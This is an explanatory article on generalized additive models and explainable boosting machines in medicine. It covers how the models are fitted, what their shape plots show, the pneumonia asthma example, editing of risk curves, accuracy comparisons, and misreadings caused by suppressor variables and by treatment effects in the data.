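# Generalized additive models: what makes them interpretable, and whether clinicians can read them

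## How a generalized additive model works

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by adding up contributions, one from each input. Each contribution depends on that input alone, so it can be drawn as a curve. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s as an extension of ordinary regression. From about 2012, machine-learning researchers revived the idea with new fitting methods, offering it as an alternative to neural networks and large collections of decision trees, which are too complex to draw this way. They have recommended GAMs especially for medicine, where a doctor may want to check a model before acting on its prediction. There is still little evidence on whether doctors can read the curves.

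### From straight lines to curves

Linear regression is the simplest additive model. It has the form

E[y] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ

where y is the outcome, x₁ to xₚ are the inputs (a patient's age, say, or blood pressure), and E[y] is the expected outcome, meaning the average for cases with those inputs. The intercept b₀ is a starting value. Each of the other b's is a slope. If the slope for age is 0.02, one more year adds 0.02 to the prediction, and it adds the same 0.02 at thirty as at eighty.

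Many medical outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a patient dies. The expected outcome is then the probability p of the event, but a plain sum can fall below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this problem by adding on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2, 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of about +2.2. Every number on this scale corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. The formula p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) converts a total s back to a probability.

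Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the sum and dropped the straight lines. Their model is

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each f is a function of a single input, and the fitting procedure estimates its form from the data, without a preset formula. The link function g connects the expected outcome, E[y], to the scale on which the model adds. For a numerical outcome, g usually leaves E[y] unchanged. For a yes/no outcome, g is normally the logit, which converts a probability to log-odds. (The inverse of g converts the sum into a prediction, though writers on GAMs often describe this as passing the sum through the link function.) Hastie and Tibshirani used the logit because it keeps probabilities in range and because a population's background risk enters as a constant in the sum, which suits medical problems where the question is what raises or lowers a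 known risk.

*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) introduced the now usual name for the f's, shape functions, though some medical papers call them risk functions. A shape plot graphs one of these functions, with the input on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis.

One of Hastie and Tibshirani's examples illustrates what the curves add. The data covered 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The model used age, year of operation and the number of lymph nodes under the arm that contained cancer to predict whether a patient would survive at least five years. With straight lines, it accounted for 7% of the deviance, a measure of misfit between predictions and records. Curves raised this to 13%, which is still not much. Other statisticians had already inspected plots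 of the errors for the same data and chosen a cubic term for age and a logarithm for the number of lymph nodes. Hastie and Tibshirani's procedure arrived at very similar shapes automatically.

A single free-form function of all the inputs together would be even more general. But estimating it at a given point requires averaging over cases that are close to that point on every input at once. With many inputs, there are few such cases, so the average has to include cases that are further away. A function of one input avoids this problem, because plenty of patients are close to 78 years old, even if few of them are also close to a particular combination of blood pressure, temperature and heart rate.

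Adding 5 to the age function everywhere and subtracting 5 from b₀ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the height of a curve has no meaning until a convention sets it. The common convention, described in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023), is to centre each function so that its average over the population is 0. Where the curve on a shape plot lies above zero, that value of the input raises the total relative to the input's average contribution, and where it lies below zero, it lowers the total. The intercept is then the average total.

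### One patient, step by step

In this invented example, a model predicts whether a hospital patient will die. The patient is 78 years old, takes 32 breaths a minute and has a systolic blood pressure of 135. To read the age plot, a reader finds 78 on the horizontal axis and reads the curve's height at that point from the vertical axis, which is +1.0. Reading the other two plots the same way gives +0.8 for respiratory rate and −0.3 for blood pressure. The baseline of −3.0 is the intercept, a single number that isn't read from any plot.

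| Term | Patient's value | Contribution (log-odds) | Running total | Running total as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −3.0 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Age | 78 | +1.0 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Respiratory rate | 32 | +0.8 | −1.2 | 23.1% |
| Blood pressure | 135 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 18.2% |

The final step is 1/(1 + exp(1.5)) = 1/5.48, or 18.2%. Nothing else goes into the prediction.

The contributions are the same whatever order they are added in, but the percentages in the last column depend on the order. Blood pressure's contribution of −0.3 lowers the risk by 4.9 percentage points when added last, but would lower it by only 1.2 points if added directly to the baseline. This is partly why log-odds are awkward to read. In a real example, the pneumonia model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the age curve runs from −0.25 for patients under 50 to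 about +0.35 for those 85 and over.

### Backfitting, and why it gives smooth curves

Fitting a GAM means finding its curves, which is difficult because the right curve for one input depends on all the others. If older patients also tend to breathe faster, a curve for age fitted alone would include part of the effect of breathing rate. Hastie and Tibshirani dealt with this with a procedure called backfitting, which they credit to Friedman and Stuetzle (1981).

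1. Set b₀ to the average outcome and every function to zero.
2. Take the first input. From each case's outcome, subtract b₀ and the current contributions of all the other inputs. The remainder, or partial residual, is what this input has left to account for.
3. Plot the partial residuals against the input and run a smoother through the points. The resulting curve replaces the old function for that input.
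4. Do the same for the next input, and keep going round all of them until the total squared error stops falling.

A smoother is any method that draws a curve through a scatter of points. Hastie and Tibshirani mostly used a simple one that fits a straight line by least squares to the nearest cases on either side of each point and keeps the line's height at that point. The span is the share of the data in each neighbourhood. If each neighbourhood holds a single case, the curve passes through every data point, and if each holds all the cases, the curve is the ordinary regression line. They chose a span between these extremes by leaving out each case in turn and checking how well the rest predicted it. The curve is smooth because adjacent points share nearly all their neighbours, so its height can change only a little from one point to the next.

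Fitting a yes/no outcome requires an outer loop around backfitting, because outcomes of 0 and 1 have no finite log-odds. The procedure gives each case a stand-in outcome on the log-odds scale, equal to its current total plus (y − p)/(p(1 − p)), where y is the recorded outcome and p is the current predicted probability. It backfits the curves to these stand-ins, weighting each case by p(1 − p), then computes new stand-ins from the new curves and repeats until the fit stops improving.

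Many later GAMs use splines, which are smooth curves made of simple mathematical pieces. Fitting these models means minimising the prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σ ∫ f″(x)² dx, where f″ measures how sharply a curve bends. A large λ pushes every curve towards a straight line, while a small λ lets the curves follow the data closely.

### Boosted trees, and why they give steps

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its functions from decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, using yes/no questions such as whether the patient is over 65, and assigns one value to each leaf. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the EBM in InterpretML, a free software package described in their paper *InterpretML*.

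*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the training algorithm. The algorithm divides each numerical input into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases, and starts every function at zero. Using only the first input, it then fits a very small tree to the residuals, which are the errors the model still makes on each case. It multiplies the tree's values by a small number, the learning rate, and adds them to the function for that input. It then recalculates the residuals and moves on to the next input, cycling through all the inputs many times. Computer scientists call this boosting, which means training many weak models in sequence, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Backfitting also cycles through the inputs, but at each visit it replaces the old curve with a new one instead of making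 a small addition to it.

Each function has steps because it is built from trees. Suppose the first tree for age splits at 65, and the average residual is −0.5 below the split and +1.0 above it. With a learning rate of 0.04, the age function becomes −0.02 below 65 and +0.04 above. A later age tree splits at 80, with average residuals of −0.25 below and +1.5 above, so it adds −0.01 below 80 and +0.06 above. The function now has three levels: −0.03 below 65, +0.03 from 65 to 80, and +0.10 above 80. Thousands more trees add more levels, but the function stays flat between neighbouring cut points. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) calls such a function piecewise constant. At prediction time, each function is a lookup table with one entry per bin.

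The software trains the model several times, 16 by default, on different samples of the data and averages the results. The spread between the trained models supplies the error bars on the plots. By default, the software also no longer rotates strictly through the inputs. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation, releases since February 2024 begin with several hundred heavily restrained rounds that set the basic shape of each curve. They also mix in "greedy" steps, which go out of turn to the input expected to improve the model most. Both changes can improve accuracy and alter the curves, so two analysts using different versions of the package on the same data may see somewhat different graphs.

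Lou and colleagues (2012) found that GAMs built from smooth curves, called splines, were less accurate than GAMs built from trees, though they conceded that smooth curves look nicer. On 1,030 samples of concrete, the typical error in predicted strength was 5.67 with splines and 4.89 with their best tree-based method. Across all their datasets, trees cut the error by about 5%. Some curves also sloped differently in the two kinds of model. Lou and colleagues explained that many real relations are not smooth. For example, water freezes at one temperature, and people make decisions by cut-offs. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, chose tree-based GAMs because they were looking for sudden jumps in patients' risk, such as a sharp rise once systolic blood pressure falls below 80. They also warned that some apparent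 jumps may come from a shortage of data in that range.

### Pairs of inputs

A sum of single-input functions cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) illustrate this with the function log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The logarithm equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃), so it is a sum of single-input functions even though it contains both x₁ and x₃. The product x₂x₃ cannot be written as a function of x₂ plus a function of x₃, because the effect of changing x₂ depends on x₃.

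Their remedy was to add a few functions of two inputs:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

They named the result a GA2M, and most EBMs are GA2Ms. A function of two inputs is drawn as a heat map instead of a curve, with one input on each axis and colour showing the contribution. If the invented hospital model had a term for age and respiratory rate together, the reader would find the cell for 78 years and 32 breaths a minute and match its colour to the key. A contribution of +0.1 would raise the total from −1.5 to −1.4, and the probability from 18.2% to 19.8%.

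The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Caruana and colleagues had 46 inputs, which made 1,035 pairs, and kept ten. In a lecture on EBMs, Caruana (2020) described how the algorithm chooses pairs. It first fits all the single-input functions, freezes them, and computes the residuals. A quick test named FAST then ranks the pairs. For each pair, FAST makes one cut on each input, dividing the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries all the possible cuts and scores the pair by the smallest error. The algorithm then fits the top-ranked pairs with the same boosting it used for the single inputs. Lou and colleagues found in 2013 that adding a handful of pairs brought GAMs close to the accuracy of unrestricted models on many datasets, and sometimes above it.

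### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

An inherently interpretable model is one whose own structure is intended to serve as the explanation. Linear models, short lists of rules and GAMs are examples. The figures in the patient's table are the calculation itself, so the explanation matches what the model computes. Nori and colleagues call such models "glassbox" and contrast them with "blackbox" methods, which try to explain any kind of model from outside. Those methods produce what is more often called a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's predictions that a separate method generates after training.

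The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes many altered copies of one case, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation for that case. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. An input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added.

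Both methods can produce a list of signed numbers that looks much like the contributions in a GAM. But LIME's simple model may fit the original model badly, even close to the case being explained. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

Reading these models takes two kinds of knowledge that few people have together. Domain experts know the subject, such as what 32 breaths a minute means in a patient of 78. Modelling experts know how statistical models work, including what log-odds are and why a curve has steps. Most clinicians are only domain experts, yet Nori and colleagues give vetting by doctors as one reason to make models interpretable. The mismatch also arises outside medicine. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes EBMs as accurate and transparent, but adds that domain knowledge will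 not necessarily justify their explanations. A modeller can read a curve and never notice that it makes no physical sense, which an engineer would notice if she could read the plot.

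## What the additive structure lets a reader see

The claim that a GAM is interpretable by construction rests on a short argument about its form.

1. The model is a sum of an intercept and one contribution from each term.
2. Each term depends on one input, or on two if it is a pairwise interaction.
3. A function of one input has an exact graph, and a function of two inputs has an exact heat map.
4. The drawings, together with the intercept and the link function, are therefore enough to reproduce any prediction. They are the model itself and not an approximation of it.

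The second premise matters most because a random forest, which averages the outputs of many large decision trees, is also a kind of sum, but each tree may use a dozen inputs, and nobody can draw a function of a dozen inputs. The third premise is strictly true of an EBM because each of its functions is a finite table. It also holds for neural additive models, which are GAMs with a small neural network for each input, because each network's output can be plotted as a curve against its input, even though nobody can read the network's weights.

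The plots of a generalized additive model exactly match its calculation. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, say this exactness separates such models from post-hoc explanations. It does not show whether a particular reader understands the plots.

The sum also makes comparisons simple. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues trained, the age curve is at 0 for a 70-year-old and at +0.35 for an 86-year-old. On that curve, the extra sixteen years multiply the odds of death by exp(0.35), or about 1.4, whatever else is wrong with the patient. In a random forest, the same sixteen years could have a different effect on every patient. (The pneumonia model also has heat maps that involve age, so the figure of 1.4 is only the age curve's share of the effect.)

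### Seeing the parts and seeing the whole

A reader may understand every part of a model but not the whole. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) therefore distinguishes simulatability from decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can take it in all at once, or can at least work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation.

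GAMs do well on decomposability. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the GAM as an example of a mostly decomposable model, and Billa and colleagues also class EBMs as decomposable. Lipton points out that the inputs must also mean something to the reader. Age meets this requirement, but an anonymous score computed from twenty other measurements does not.

Simulatability depends on a model's size. Lipton argued that no family of models is simulatable by nature, since a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and ten heat maps. A reader could work out one patient's risk by hand by taking a value from each of the 56 graphs and adding them up. But nobody can hold 56 graphs in mind and see how the risk varies across all the combinations of inputs.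 Caruana and colleagues printed only 28 of the graphs and conceded that the cramped layout made them harder to read.

Their second, far larger model used 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Since no one could study that many graphs, they sorted the terms by contribution for each patient and displayed the top six. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the four largest contributions came from counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. The next two came from an antibiotic and a heart drug.

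Those six contributions add up to about 1.5. Moving from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 93% takes a rise of nearly 5 on the log-odds scale. Each of the six numbers is exact, but together they account for less than a third of that rise, and thousands of smaller terms supply the rest. Caruana and colleagues acknowledged that six terms do not fully explain a prediction, but added that the terms relevant to one patient often number fewer than 100.

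### The pneumonia case

The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from a project in the mid-1990s. Researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

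The team was also testing a less accurate system that produced rules in words, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

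A model with this pattern predicts correctly as long as doctors keep treating asthma patients the same way. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, it could send home patients whose low death rate depended on being in hospital.

The neural networks had presumably picked up the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, so a network might predict a lower risk for pregnant women without anyone knowing.

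Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph with a lower value for patients with asthma. The team described two repairs: setting the term to zero, so that a history of asthma no longer affects the prediction, or having experts redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Both leave the other 55 terms unchanged, although inputs correlated with asthma may still carry some of its effect. Logistic regression allows the same repairs, since it is also a sum.

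In the plots, the researchers found problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data held no heart rates between 40 and 120. Rates in that range had been entered as zero, which meant normal or not measured, and 91% of patients had that value.

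Whether such a pattern needs repair depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, noted that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to know which patients will die under the usual care. But a doctor deciding on treatment needs to know what would happen without that care.

The asthma case is good evidence that an additive model exposes patterns of this kind, but weaker evidence that doctors will find them. The asthma rule was first discovered as a plain-language sentence, and readers needed no medical training to find it odd. In the later study, modelling researchers already knew about asthma when they looked at the graphs. Doctors supplied the explanation in the 1990s, but Caruana and colleagues did not test whether practising doctors would spot such problems in shape plots unaided.

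### Jumps at round numbers

Treatment had visibly changed a risk curve in the asthma case, and Lengerich and colleagues looked systematically for similar effects. They reasoned that a patient's risk without treatment should change smoothly as a blood measurement gets worse. If doctors start treating at a round-number threshold, patients just above it benefit and patients just below it do not, so the recorded risk drops suddenly at the threshold. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the curve rises to a peak and then falls, and the sickest patients seem safer than moderately sick ones. Simulations that varied the treatment's benefit and how strictly doctors followed the threshold produced both shapes.

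They then wrote two automatic tests to run on each curve of an EBM. The first finds jumps by replacing each step with a sloping line and checking which version fits the recorded outcomes better. The second finds places where a rising curve turns downward. It skips curves that fall and then rise, because the low point usually marks a healthy range. Both tests need a separate curve for each input, which an additive model has, unlike a neural network.

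One of their datasets was the pneumonia data from the 1990s project, collected at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Risk rose rapidly as blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, went from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stayed level up to 80. Levels of creatinine, another marker of kidney function, above 5 mg/dL were associated with better survival, although they indicate advanced kidney failure. A history of chest pain was associated with more than 30% lower odds of death, asthma with 20% lower odds and chronic lung disease with 18%. Caruana and colleagues used the same records, so the asthma figure does not independently confirm their finding.

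The other data came from intensive care units at one hospital, in three successive releases of a public database called MIMIC. The releases contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays, and comparing them shows how the curves changed as medical practice changed.

| Input | Pattern in the risk curve | Change across the releases |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Sharp rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then level up to 100 | Much weaker in recent data |
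| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the jump at 80 remains |
| Sodium | Risk falls above 150 mEq/L and is lower above 155 than at 145 | Present in all three |
| Creatinine | Highest risk at 3–5 mg/dL, lower beyond that | Stronger in the newest release than in the one before |

The newest release also records treatments, which allowed a partial check on the explanation. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL, and patients received more water and electrolytes where the sodium curve turned down. This fits the idea that treatment caused the dips, but Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies would have to establish the cause. They also suggest that moderately ill patients might benefit from treatments that doctors now reserve for the most severe cases. A hospital that ranked patients by any accurate model of these data could mistakenly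 move care away from those with the highest sodium.

### Editing the curves

Because the model is additive, a reader who finds a suspicious stretch of a curve can change that stretch alone. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents an early version of a program for doing this with a mouse. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, flatten it, join its ends with a straight line, or make it rise steadily. Other panels show the effect on accuracy, the kinds of patients affected, and a log of edits, which the user can reverse.

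*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how two physicians on the research team used the finished tool. One had trained an EBM-style model on 26,564 children to predict which of them would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the temperature plot, risk peaked at about 96°F, higher than at 95°F. The physician knew of no reason for this and smoothed the peak away. A small dip in risk between 103 and 104°F looked like another effect of treatment, perhaps because doctors gave a drug to reduce the fever and waited to see if it worked. The physician flattened the dip, worried that the model might otherwise understate the risk for a child with a high fever.

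The physician also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, despite suspecting that most of the lowest readings were measurement errors. In sepsis, a missed case is worse than a false alarm, so the edit reflects a value judgement as well as medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues note that a model for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, would need different edits.

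To edit the pneumonia model, a machine-learning researcher operated the program while discussing the plots with a physician and two colleagues. They set the asthma term to zero, smoothed a sudden rise at age 87, and removed a drop in risk after age 100, where there were few patients in the data. The last edit affected 28 patients, turned two correct predictions into false alarms, and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

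An accuracy figure like this cannot show whether an edit is right. The test data record what happened to patients under the care they received, while the edit is meant for decisions about that care, so good and bad edits can both lower measured accuracy. Seven data scientists tried the program on a loan model that lowered the predicted chance of repayment for applicants with very little debt, and they disagreed about whether to change this. Five found the pattern plausible, since such people may have little experience with loans, but two of those five raised the scores anyway. One of the two also worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

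The sessions show that a physician working with modelling researchers can find and change questionable parts of a model. Both physicians were on the team that built the tool, so their success is weak evidence that clinicians seeing such plots for the first time could do the same. When the paper appeared, the team was planning to adapt the edited sepsis model for use in a large hospital, but the paper reported no results for patients.

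### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Developers can instead train the most accurate model available and explain its predictions afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a leading critic of using this approach for important decisions. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that an explanation from a separate method can misdescribe the model and give it unearned authority. They think developers should first check whether a readable model would be just as accurate.

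Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of the score, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race beyond the effects of age and criminal record. Rudin and colleagues reply that an input can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. They add that a very small decision tree predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which may need more than 130 inputs. But part of ProPublica's difficulty was that the formula behind COMPAS is a trade secret. A hospital that owns a complex model can at least feed it altered cases and observe the results.

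They think a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that some will reasonably decide not to. They also prefer models whose calculation a person can understand in full, not just in part. A GAM with ten curves meets this standard much better than one with 4,456 terms.

### Whether additive models are less accurate

Rudin and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is their answer to the common objection that a sum of simple functions must miss patterns a more flexible model would catch. They say most methods perform about equally well on data in tables, where each column means something by itself. Many different models then come close to the best possible accuracy, and some of them are likely to be readable. They accept that neural networks do better on images, sound and text, and propose networks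 with a more readable design for these data.

On the pneumonia data, the GA2M's AUC was 0.857, against 0.849 for the best conventional boosted-tree model and 0.846 for a random forest. On hospital readmission, the GA2M and the boosted trees tied at 0.783. When Wang and colleagues repeated the pneumonia comparison in 2021, they obtained 0.853 for a tree-based GAM and 0.850 for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. They also found that XGBoost and the random forest predicted the same drop in risk after age 100, though it was harder to detect in those models. In 2025, Lengerich and colleagues found that their GAMs were about as accurate as XGBoost and neural networks.

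These comparisons come from researchers who develop or promote GAMs. Habbous, Austin and colleagues (2026) do neither. In *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, they predicted from health records which of 12 million adults in Ontario would die within a year, and 1% did. Their most accurate model came from CatBoost, another boosted-tree program.

| Model | AUC | Average gap between predicted and actual death rates (percentage points) | Training time |
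|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.933 | 0.03 | 12 minutes |
| EBM with 20 pairwise interactions | 0.931 | 0.08 | 62 minutes |
| Logistic regression | 0.926 | 0.22 | 1 minute |

The EBM was only slightly less accurate than CatBoost, though Habbous and colleagues describe EBMs as sacrificing accuracy for explainability. Given 1,000 pairs of one person who died and one who survived, CatBoost would put about two more pairs in the right order than the EBM. The researchers adjusted both models' settings by hand, so either model might have done better with other settings. An EBM without interactions scored 0.926, but it also had only a twentieth as many training rounds, so the difference may have nothing to do with the interactions.

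Billa and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting numerical outcomes. At predicting yes/no outcomes, which is what most medical models do, no method was consistently best. The test did not include black-box models, so its results can help readers choose among interpretable models but don't show whether these are less accurate than black-box ones. For that comparison, they cite a separate study by Kruschel and colleagues, which they regard as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

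The accuracy objection is therefore weak for tabular medical records. But the same figures also weaken the accuracy argument for choosing a GAM over ordinary logistic regression, which scored only 0.005 below the EBM in Ontario. A stronger reason to prefer the GAM is that it can show a peak at a creatinine level of 3 or a jump at age 80, which the straight lines of logistic regression cannot.

### Questions that stay hard to compute

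Some questions about a model are hard to answer even when it can be drawn exactly. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) examined how much computation several formally defined explanations require. They call a question easy if the computing time grows moderately with the size of the model. For hard questions, computer scientists believe that the computing time of any method grows explosively in the worst cases.

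One such explanation is the minimum sufficient reason, the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's yes/no answer whatever values the other inputs take. The invented hospital patient from earlier had a total of −1.5, from a baseline of −3.0 and contributions of +1.0 for age, +0.8 for respiratory rate and −0.3 for blood pressure. Suppose the model predicts death when the total is zero or more, so it predicts survival for this patient, and the three curves peak at +1.2, +1.6 and +1.4. Changing age could then add at most 0.2 to the total, respiratory rate 0.8 and blood pressure 1.7.

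If blood pressure stays at 135, the total cannot exceed −0.5 however the other two inputs change, so the model still predicts survival. Fixing only age or only respiratory rate does not guarantee that prediction. Blood pressure is therefore the minimum sufficient reason, although its contribution was the smallest of the three. This is easy to calculate because it requires only the highest or lowest point of each curve. Finding the smallest set of inputs whose change could reverse the prediction is easy for the same reason.

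These two questions are easy to answer for any GAM whose inputs can each take only a small, fixed number of values. Bassan and colleagues show that when inputs can take any value in a range, the questions remain easy for spline curves but become hard for neural additive models and EBMs. They point out that sorting inputs into bins, which EBM software does routinely, can make hard questions easy again.

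Other questions stay hard even with binned inputs, such as whether a given input can ever change the yes/no answer. A reader can see at a glance that the input's curve is not flat, but a small contribution changes the answer only if some combination of the other inputs brings the total close enough to zero. With 46 inputs and ten possible values for each, there are 10⁴⁶ combinations. Shortcuts often rule out most of them, but no known method does so in every case.

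How hard SHAP values are to compute depends on which model output they explain. For the log-odds total of a GAM without interactions, if the inputs are independent, an input's SHAP value is its contribution minus its average contribution. Computing exact SHAP values for the yes/no answer is a hard counting problem, though rounding the model's numbers can make it manageable when the inputs are binned.

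Bassan and colleagues left pairwise interactions for future work. Since a GAM is a GA2M whose interaction terms are all zero, any problem that is hard for GAMs is at least as hard for GA2Ms. Problems that are easy for GAMs may become harder, because once an input appears in a heat map, its highest point depends on the other inputs.

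## What a correctly read curve does not show

A shape plot describes the model exactly, but doctors usually want to learn about patients. They can read every curve correctly and still draw false conclusions about those patients. A curve shows how the prediction changes with one input while the other inputs stay fixed. It does not show whether the input is associated with the outcome (whether the outcome is more or less common among patients with high values), let alone whether changing the input would change the outcome.

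### Inputs that only cancel noise

A suppressor variable is an input that is unrelated to the outcome but helps a model cancel noise in another input. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, argue that the usual way of reading a GAM credits such inputs with importance they do not have. Clark and colleagues' slides on the paper (2026) give an example with two inputs. Let y be the outcome and d a disturbance independent of y. The inputs are

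x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

Because x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly, the model gives x₁ a weight of +1 and x₂ a weight of −1. The plot for x₂ therefore slopes down as steeply as the plot for x₁ slopes up, yet someone who knew only x₂ could do no better than guess the average value of y.

The weight of −1 is correct. If x₁ is 5, then y is 2 when x₂ is 3, and y is 1 when x₂ is 4. The curve accurately shows that, among cases with the same x₁, a higher x₂ goes with a lower y. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that cases with a high x₂ tend to have a low y.

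*Explainable AI needs formalization*, a 2024 paper, describes a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then has to correct each reading for the patient's age, so its age curve slopes down. A doctor might conclude that old age protects against the disease, or reject a sound model because the curve looks absurd. According to the slides, researchers could also waste time on hypotheses about a suppressor like age, and changing a suppressor's value would not change the real outcome.

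For linear models there is a simple correction, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 and which *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses. It replaces each weight with a number called the activation pattern:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

Here ŷ is the prediction, Var(ŷ) is its variance, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In the example, ŷ equals y. Because d is independent of y, the covariance of x₁ = y + d with y is Var(y), so a₁ = 1, and the covariance of x₂ = d with y is zero, so a₂ = 0.

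PatternGAM, a method by Clark and colleagues, extends this idea to curves. The covariance formula still works if we replace each input with its contribution, but the result is hard to interpret because shape functions can have very different scales. PatternGAM therefore redraws each curve in three steps.

1. Replace each patient's value of the input with its contribution, fᵢ(xᵢ).
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from this one number. The fit gives a slope bᵢ and a constant cᵢ.
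3. Plot bᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + cᵢ in place of the original curve.

For a suppressor the slope is close to zero, so the new curve is flat. The method can stretch, flatten or flip a curve but cannot otherwise change its shape, so the result does not always show the true relation between the input and the outcome. The redrawn curves also no longer add up to the model's prediction, so a reader who wants to check a patient's score still needs the original curves.

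Clark and colleagues tested PatternGAM on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which the researchers know which pixels carry information. It located these pixels significantly better than popular explanation methods and better than the ordinary reading of a GAM. They also applied it to COMPAS and to MIMIC-IV, the newest of the intensive care releases. In a model of hospital deaths, it identified inputs in three roles:

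| Role | Relation to death when the input is taken alone | Use in the GAM |
|---|---|---|
| Classical suppressor | None | The model uses it |
| Negative suppressor | Some | The model uses it in the opposite direction |
| Indirect cause | Predictive | The model does not use it |

A flat curve does not rule out an association, so the last row matters as much as the first. These cases are illustrations, not tests, because nobody knows the true role of each input in hospital records.

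### Associations that are not causes

An input can be associated with the outcome without affecting it. Pneumonia patients with asthma had a low predicted risk because of the treatment they received. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes another such association in MIMIC-II, an intensive care dataset. The risk curve for the PF ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, drops sharply at 332. Hospitals usually don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. Patients with that value did die less often, but only because it marked people whose doctors had seen no need for the test.

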